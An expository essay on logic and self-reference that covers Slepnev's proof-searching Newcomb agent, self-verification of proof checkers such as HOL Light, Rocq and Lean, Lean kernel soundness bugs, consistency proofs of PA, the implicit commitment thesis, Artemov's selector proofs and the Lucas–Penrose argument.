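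The agent in the earlier Newcomb example took both boxes because it first tried 0 for taking the closed box alone, which is less than the 1,000 for taking both. If it instead first tries 500 for the closed box and 100 for both, it takes only the closed box and gets the million. The problem and the strength of PA are the same in both cases, so an analyst who doesn't know the search order can't predict what this agent will do, however strong the analyst's system is.

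### Proof checkers that reason about themselves

Proof checkers are real programs that mathematicians use to verify proofs written in a formal language. The kernel is the part that decides whether to accept a proof, and users want a guarantee that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, whatever the input. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that if a bug in the kernel allows a proof of the proposition False, a user can then prove any statement.

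A kernel is trustworthy if its logic is consistent and its code follows the rules of that logic. Gödel's theorem is an obstacle only to proving consistency. The logic may be able to prove that the code follows its rules, because the code could do so even if the rules led to a contradiction.

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) uses the proof checker HOL Light to verify a detailed but imperfect model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. The model omits the rules for introducing definitions. HOL Light's logic is a form of higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. Using full HOL Light, including its axiom of infinity, Harrison proved that the logic without that axiom is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he added an axiom to HOL Light stating that a sufficiently large universe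 of sets exists.

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to examine where this boundary lies. Higher-order logic without an axiom of infinity has a model with one individual and two truth values, in which every type contains finitely many objects. Plain Isabelle/HOL can describe this model and so prove the logic consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to this logic because it is too weak to express arithmetic in the way the theorem requires.

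Benzmüller and Kirchner then consider two ways of requiring infinitely many individuals. One adds a sentence for each n stating that at least n individuals exist. Any contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and a large enough finite model satisfies those, so plain Isabelle/HOL still proves consistency. The other adds a single axiom stating that some function sends different individuals to different individuals but doesn't reach all of them. No finite model satisfies this axiom. They prove that the logic with this axiom and a form of the axiom of choice is consistent, but only after adding a large universe of sets to Isabelle/HOL. Every type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers, so they need only a small part of that universe.

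Kumar, Arthan, Myreen and Owens extended Harrison's work to the rules for definitions and verified an implementation of the kernel. They did their proofs in HOL4, another HOL system. As Benzmüller and Kirchner explain, they made the existence of the universe of sets an assumption of the soundness theorem instead of adding it as an axiom. HOL4 therefore proves that if such a universe exists, the logic is sound, just as PA proves that if PA+1 is consistent, Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box. The Candle project later built on this result.

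Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted a logic that could use results about a copy of itself, with self-modifying agents in mind. They study an "inner" HOL within an "outer" HOL, and their method links statements in the outer logic to a model of the inner one. To obtain that model, they assume that the outer logic has a "large enough" type. They intend this assumption to be comparable to assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach it from smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

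The same limit applies to Coq, now called Rocq. In Coq and Lean, checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. The MetaCoq project used Coq to verify a type checker for a large part of Coq's core language. It assumed as an axiom that every computation in that language terminates. This axiom implies that the language is consistent, so Coq cannot prove the axiom if Coq itself is consistent.

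For Lean, the consistency proof and the verification of the code are separate projects. Mario Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if, for every n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, and reports partial progress on verifying that the checker's code follows the rules of Lean's logic.

Even a consistent logic can prove false statements, as PA+¬Con(PA) does. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) therefore proves something stronger than consistency. It shows that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Someone who accepts those cardinals can therefore accept a Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture. Bresolin and Mamino used Lean to check the main part of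 the argument that Lean proves every such statement the set theory proves. To formally prove the other direction, which would justify trusting Lean, someone still has to formalise Carneiro's model in a checker for set theory.

None of this prevents errors in the kernel's code, and people found several in Lean in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to make the kernel accept a proof of False. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, three days after that bug was fixed. The disproof exploited a different bug, in how the kernel handled certain recursive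 types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

A second, independent checker offers some protection. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the checker nanoda did not have the bug Kumar used, but he could get past nanoda too, through an unrelated bug in it. In a later case, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel, although the developers believe the checker from *Lean4Lean* would have rejected it.

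The Lean Language Reference also describes a bug that depended on the order of the kernel's calculations. The kernel sometimes failed to detect that two expressions were equal, which was harmless in itself. But it stored successful comparisons and combined them, so it could reject a comparison made directly and accept the same one after two others had succeeded. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find an input that exploited this to prove False.

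These were faults in the code, so a stronger axiom about Lean's logic would not have exposed them. Trying to prove that the code follows the rules would have exposed them, and that proof may be possible in Lean itself, without a stronger system.

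## Why believe that the agent's system is sound?

ZFC proves that Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box when the agent searches PA, but this proof convinces only someone who trusts ZFC. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked which system shows that A()=1, and why anyone believes that system is sound. The replies were that whatever people normally use to reason about the soundness of PA would do, and that assuming PA's soundness does no further harm when the agent already calls a halting oracle, which nobody can build. That comparison is weak because one can stipulate an oracle when describing an imaginary agent, but whether PA is sound is a mathematical question that nobody can settle by stipulation.

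### What proofs of soundness assume

If PA is consistent, every proof of its consistency uses something that PA lacks. ZFC's proof uses the axiom that an infinite set exists, from which one can construct the set of all natural numbers. The most important step is to check PA's induction axioms. Suppose 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does. If some numbers lacked the property, they would form a set with a smallest member. That member is not 0, so the number before it has the property, but then the member has it too, which is a contradiction. The argument is unlikely to reassure anyone who doubts induction, because the claim that every such set has a smallest member is induction in another form.

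One can prove the same result with much less than set theory by adding a new, undefined symbol for truth to PA. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, describe a theory of this kind called CT. Its axioms state that:

- a simple statement such as an equation is true if and only if the numbers in it are related as it states;
- the negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true;
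- "φ and ψ" is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true;
- "for every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

CT also extends PA's induction axioms to formulas that contain the new symbol. One can then prove, by induction on the length of a proof, that every line of every proof in PA is true. This argument needs the extended induction, because without it the truth axioms yield no arithmetical theorems that PA lacks.

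Gerhard Gentzen's proof, published in 1936, makes no use of truth. It uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite. After ω come ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ is the first one beyond every tower of this kind. If each ordinal in a sequence is smaller than the one before, the sequence stops after finitely many steps. Gentzen's argument goes as follows:

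1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA.
2. Describe a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce ordinals that get smaller forever, which is impossible.

Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, so numbers can code these ordinals. A theory with much less induction than PA can then verify steps 1 and 2. Only step 3 goes beyond PA. For each particular ordinal below ε₀, PA can prove that no endless descent starts there, but it cannot prove this for all of them at once.

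The assumption in step 3 also implies that if PA proves that a program halts, the program does halt. From this the analyst can derive Con(PA+1), the premise needed for Slepnev's agent. If PA+1 were inconsistent, PA would prove □⊥, the statement that a search for a contradiction in PA halts. The search would then actually halt with a contradiction, which Gentzen's proof has ruled out. Philosophers disagree about whether Gentzen's proof gives a doubter any reason to trust PA, since she would have to find the claim about ε₀ easier to accept than ordinary induction.

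None of these proofs is enough for an agent that searches ZFC. Its analyst needs the consistency of ZFC+Con(ZFC), which a consistent ZFC cannot prove. The usual way to get it is to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The sets built in fewer steps than that cardinal then form a model of ZFC. The model's natural numbers are the ordinary ones, so everything ZFC proves about them is true. But another agent could search ZFC with this assumption added, and that agent's analyst would have to assume something even stronger, as the people who verified proof checkers also found.

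### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

A proof in T that S is sound persuades only people who already trust T, so trust eventually has to come from somewhere other than a proof. Solomon Feferman thought that much of it is implicit in accepting S, and that adding reflection principles to a theory makes explicit what people who accept the theory already assumed. Philosophers call a general version of this idea the implicit commitment thesis. In Walter Dean's formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of S is thereby committed to further statements in the language of S that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

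Łełyk and Nicolai try to derive the thesis from two modest principles. Under the first, invariance, if a weak theory of arithmetic proves that a fast program can turn every proof in S′ into a proof in S, then the commitments of S include those of S′. Under the second, reflection, if the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then the commitments of that theory include "for every x, φ(x)". Take any formula φ, and let R(p,x) be the sentence "if p codes a proof in S of φ(x), then φ(x)".

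1. For any particular numbers p and x, S proves R(p,x). If p codes a proof of φ(x), S can use that proof to establish φ(x). If it does not, S can check that it does not.
2. Let S′ be S with all these sentences as extra axioms. S′ proves nothing new, and a fast program can turn its proofs into proofs in S. By invariance, the commitments of S include those of S′.
3. By the reflection principle, the commitments of S′ include the general statement that R(p,x) holds for all p and x.
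4. So do the commitments of S. For this φ, they include the statement that φ(x) is true whenever S proves φ(x).

This is uniform reflection, the principle Feferman used in his completeness theorem. Neither assumption gives this result by itself. Invariance alone would allow the commitments of S to be just its theorems, and the reflection principle alone adds nothing new for a theory like PA, whose axioms follow a fixed pattern. The derivation also rules out Turing's trick of hiding a sentence in an odd description of the axioms, because the weak theory would have to prove that the odd description yields nothing new.

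An opponent can still reject invariance. Someone who accepts PA because its axioms seem obviously true of numbers might not see S′ as just a rewording of PA, since the extra axioms of S′ are about proofs in PA. PA proves each of these axioms, but the opponent denies that proving each one carries the same commitment as accepting them all as a family of axioms.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) considers the more familiar argument that every theorem is true if the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Brauer finds this unsatisfactory as a defence of the thesis because it fails on some popular theories of truth, and where it works, the commitment comes from S together with a theory of truth, not from S alone. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) describes one difficulty with the Kripke–Feferman theory, which uses classical logic but has a weaker logic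 inside its truth predicate. Adding the statement that every theorem is true forces classical logic onto the truth predicate too.

Brauer argues from certainty instead, claiming that someone with no mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms of S has none for doubting □φ→φ. If she did have grounds for doubting □φ→φ, there would be a plausible scenario in which the axioms imply φ and φ is false. At least one axiom would be false in that scenario, so she would have grounds for doubting an axiom. Brauer requires her to accept S under a definite description of its axioms, so that she can recognise □ as meaning provability from them.

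A non-standard model looks like such a scenario. In a model of PA+¬Con(PA), all of PA's axioms and □⊥ hold, but ⊥ does not. Brauer's argument excludes the model only because the model's "proof" of ⊥ is not a finite list of sentences. Someone who understands a proof to be a finite list of sentences has a good reason to dismiss the model, but that reason relies on an understanding of finiteness that PA's axioms do not fully express.

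Dean's opposing argument starts from views about the foundations of mathematics. He calls a theory epistemically stable if some such view justifies it but nothing stronger. One of his examples is finitism, which William Tait identified with a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. Another is Daniel Isaacson's view that the theorems of PA are the arithmetical truths that one can see from an understanding of the natural numbers alone. If either view is tenable, a person can reasonably accept the corresponding theory without accepting its consistency.

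Brauer replies that finitists have no description of primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole that they could recognise as a list of things they accept, so his version of the thesis does not apply to them. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the thesis in its fully general form, but thinks a slightly weaker version still holds. Colclough (2024) points out that Dean's position also has a problem, because the claim that one may accept S and nothing beyond it fits badly with the wish to conclude, from accepting S, that its theorems are true.

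Even if the thesis is correct, it only establishes what else people who accept S should accept. Their commitment is not evidence that they were right to accept S. For example, someone who accepted PA+¬Con(PA) would be committed to the consistency of a system that proves its own inconsistency, so her commitments would contradict each other.

### Asserting only the conditional

An analyst can avoid the dispute by asserting only that if PA+1 is consistent, Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box. PA proves this conditional, but a person could accept it while undecided about whether to trust PA, because the derivation relies on elementary facts about proofs, such as the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, that already hold for theories with much less induction than PA.

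But a conditional doesn't predict which boxes the agent takes unless we also judge whether its premise is true. Mathematicians have used PA for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is some evidence that it is consistent. This is weaker evidence that PA is sound, because soundness requires more than consistency.

The positions therefore differ over what a person who accepts PA should think about the agent. If the implicit commitment thesis is correct, accepting PA commits her to A()=1, because uniform reflection for PA implies Con(PA+1). On Dean's view, she may accept every theorem the agent could find and still have no opinion about what the agent does.

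The agent accepts PA only in the sense that it acts on PA's theorems, so further commitments don't affect it. One could rewrite it to act on uniform reflection for PA as well, but it would then be a different agent with a stronger system. It could never act on all its commitments, because a system containing them all would be inconsistent, as S* is.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

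Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, rejects an assumption all these positions share, that PA cannot prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the sentence Con(PA) expresses consistency correctly. It states that no x codes a proof of 0=1, and in a non-standard model x can be an element that corresponds to no finite list of sentences. David Hilbert, whose programme called for consistency proofs, was concerned only with finite lists. Artemov therefore represents consistency as a scheme, an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0=1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

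PA proves each of these sentences by checking the number in question. To cover them all with one finite object, Artemov uses a selector proof, which consists of a program s and an ordinary proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof in PA of the sentence about x. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) notes that an algorithm can check whether a given program and proof form a selector proof.

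His example of PA+ω is the easiest to follow. Any proof in PA+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some PA+n. Con(PA+n) is an axiom of PA+ω, so the proof does not end in 0=1. PA+ω can verify that this method works for every proof, although it does not prove the single sentence Con(PA+ω). For PA, the program computes the complexity of the formulas in a proof. It then uses a definition of truth for formulas of that complexity to show that every line is true, much as in Pudlák's work on the lengths of consistency proofs.

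In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Heck (2019) objected that consistency in this sense is too weak to be of much interest. A theory with less induction than PA can prove that even PA+0=1, which has a contradiction as an axiom, is consistent in this sense. For any number n, if n does not code a proof of 0=1 in PA+0=1, then PA+0=1 can prove this by checking. If n does code such a proof, PA+0=1 still proves that it does not, because PA+0=1 proves everything.

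Artemov replies that a selector built on this trick is not a genuine consistency proof. He requires the selector to come from an informal mathematical argument that the theory is consistent. The formal part then certifies that the argument uses no axioms beyond PA's. No sound argument of this kind exists for an inconsistent theory. He adds that the orthodox view depends on a similar judgement. PA can prove an alternative consistency sentence based on an idea of J. Barkley Rosser's, and logicians dismiss that sentence as contrived.

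In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) writes part of this requirement into a definition. Given a proof in a theory, his selector collects the finitely many axioms that the proof uses. It then uses the theory's own proof that those axioms are consistent to show that the given proof does not end in 0=1. This works for PA, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and many stronger theories.

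Grobner's theorem covers every extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, including inconsistent ones. It covers PA+0=1, which trivially proves that any of its axioms are consistent. It also covers PA+¬Con(PA), which has a selector proof of its consistency and an ordinary proof of its inconsistency. A selector proof alone is therefore no reason to trust a theory. The reason has to come from the informal argument, which someone who doubts PA's induction axioms will also doubt.

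Grobner does not dispute Gödel's theorem, since selector proofs yield neither Con(PA) nor a reflection principle. But he thinks they are a reason to refine its usual interpretation. On his account, the theorem rules out a proof of the single sentence that states consistency, but not a uniform method of showing, for each given proof, that it does not end in a contradiction. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, an earlier post on the same mailing list, thought logicians had long known results of this kind. *Formalism 25* (2025) is more sympathetic and suggests that Artemov's result may let formalists escape the consequences of Gödel's theorem.

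Part of the disagreement is about what "stronger" means. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) relies on the fact that adding the scheme to PA changes nothing, while adding Con(PA) gives PA+1. But in the standard model, x ranges over exactly the ordinary numbers, so Con(PA) is true if and only if no finite list of sentences is a proof of 0=1 in PA. An analyst who wants to know what is true of the agent therefore has no reason to think Con(PA) distorts consistency.

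### Would a selector proof help the agent?

Selector proofs do not allow PA to prove what Slepnev's agent does, however one uses the word "consistency". Artemov shows that they add no theorems to PA, and the agent responds only to theorems. To prove A()=1, PA would need a general statement that certain searches fail, and separate sentences about each number do not provide that general statement.

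FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols, illustrates the difference. PA proves that for every k, PA has a proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. As in Heck's argument, either FairBot_k defects and PA can check this, or PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But PA does not prove the general statement that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k.

Slepnev's agent also requires a stronger premise than the consistency of PA, namely that PA+1 is consistent. Artemov reports a result by Kurahashi and Sinclaire that PA has no selector proof of this premise, even when it is stated as a scheme. PA does prove every sentence in that scheme if PA+1 is consistent. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives further examples of schemes for which PA proves each sentence but has no selector proof.

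One could instead build an agent that treats a selector proof as a proof of the corresponding general statement. This agent could derive Con(PA), so it would in effect search a system stronger than PA, and the analyst would again need a premise that this system lacks.

### Do outside proofs show that minds surpass machines?

An analyst can prove that the agent takes only the closed box, while the agent's system cannot. John Lucas (from 1961) and later Roger Penrose used this kind of difference to argue that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a version from a talk Lucas gave in 1996. Lucas asks anyone who claims to have a formal system that models the mind whether the system is consistent. If they can't vouch for its consistency, Lucas rejects the system. If they can, Lucas argues, then people know that the system's Gödel sentence is true although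 the system can't prove it, so the system fails to model the mind.

Hilary Putnam had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person can prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the system can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person also has to establish that the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can do this for a system complicated enough to model a human mind.

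The same reply applies to Slepnev's agent. An analyst who proves A()=1 unconditionally has either assumed that PA is sound or worked in a system such as ZFC. A program that lists the theorems of ZFC will also find the proof, so the analyst has done nothing a machine couldn't do. The human just happens to be using a stronger formal system than the agent.

The implicit commitment thesis would entitle people who accept a system to assert more than the conditional, but only if they recognise the system as a description of what they accept. Most mathematicians can do this for PA. Lucas needs a person to do it for the system that generates all of her mathematical beliefs, which could be far too long to read or could contain mistakes. Machines can also go beyond a given system in this way, since a program can easily add Con(S) to any system S it receives.

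Artemov thinks that his selector proofs undercut Lucas's argument because they allow a machine to verify its own consistency. This doesn't answer Lucas's 1996 version, which depends on whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. The machine still can't, because selector proofs add no theorems. Putnam's reply is more effective because it questions whether the human can prove that sentence either. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians don't find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, but they disagree about where the mistake is.

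Penrose later gave an argument that does not require anyone to inspect a system and judge it consistent. In outline:

1. Suppose a mathematician is a machine, and the theorems of a system F are exactly the conclusions she can reach.
2. She knows that her conclusions are true, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. She can infer that F′ is sound too, and that its Gödel sentence is therefore true.
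4. She reached this conclusion from the supposition alone, so F′ should prove it. But a sound F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

Penrose concludes that the supposition is false, but step 2 is a problem even without that supposition. By Löb's theorem, if someone's reasoning satisfies the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions and she can prove that all her own conclusions are true, her reasoning is inconsistent, whether or not she is a machine. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) raises a different objection, that Penrose's argument uses a mechanical procedure, which takes the description of a machine and returns a sentence, to try to show that the person carrying it out is doing something no machine can do.

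A truthful machine can also know, without contradiction, both that it is truthful and that it is a machine. William Reinhardt conjectured this and Timothy Carlson proved it, as Alexander (2015) describes in *Fast-collapsing theories*. Löb's theorem does not rule out such knowledge, because the machine knows that some program generates its knowledge but not which one. It therefore cannot write down the corresponding Gödel sentence and conclude that the sentence is true.
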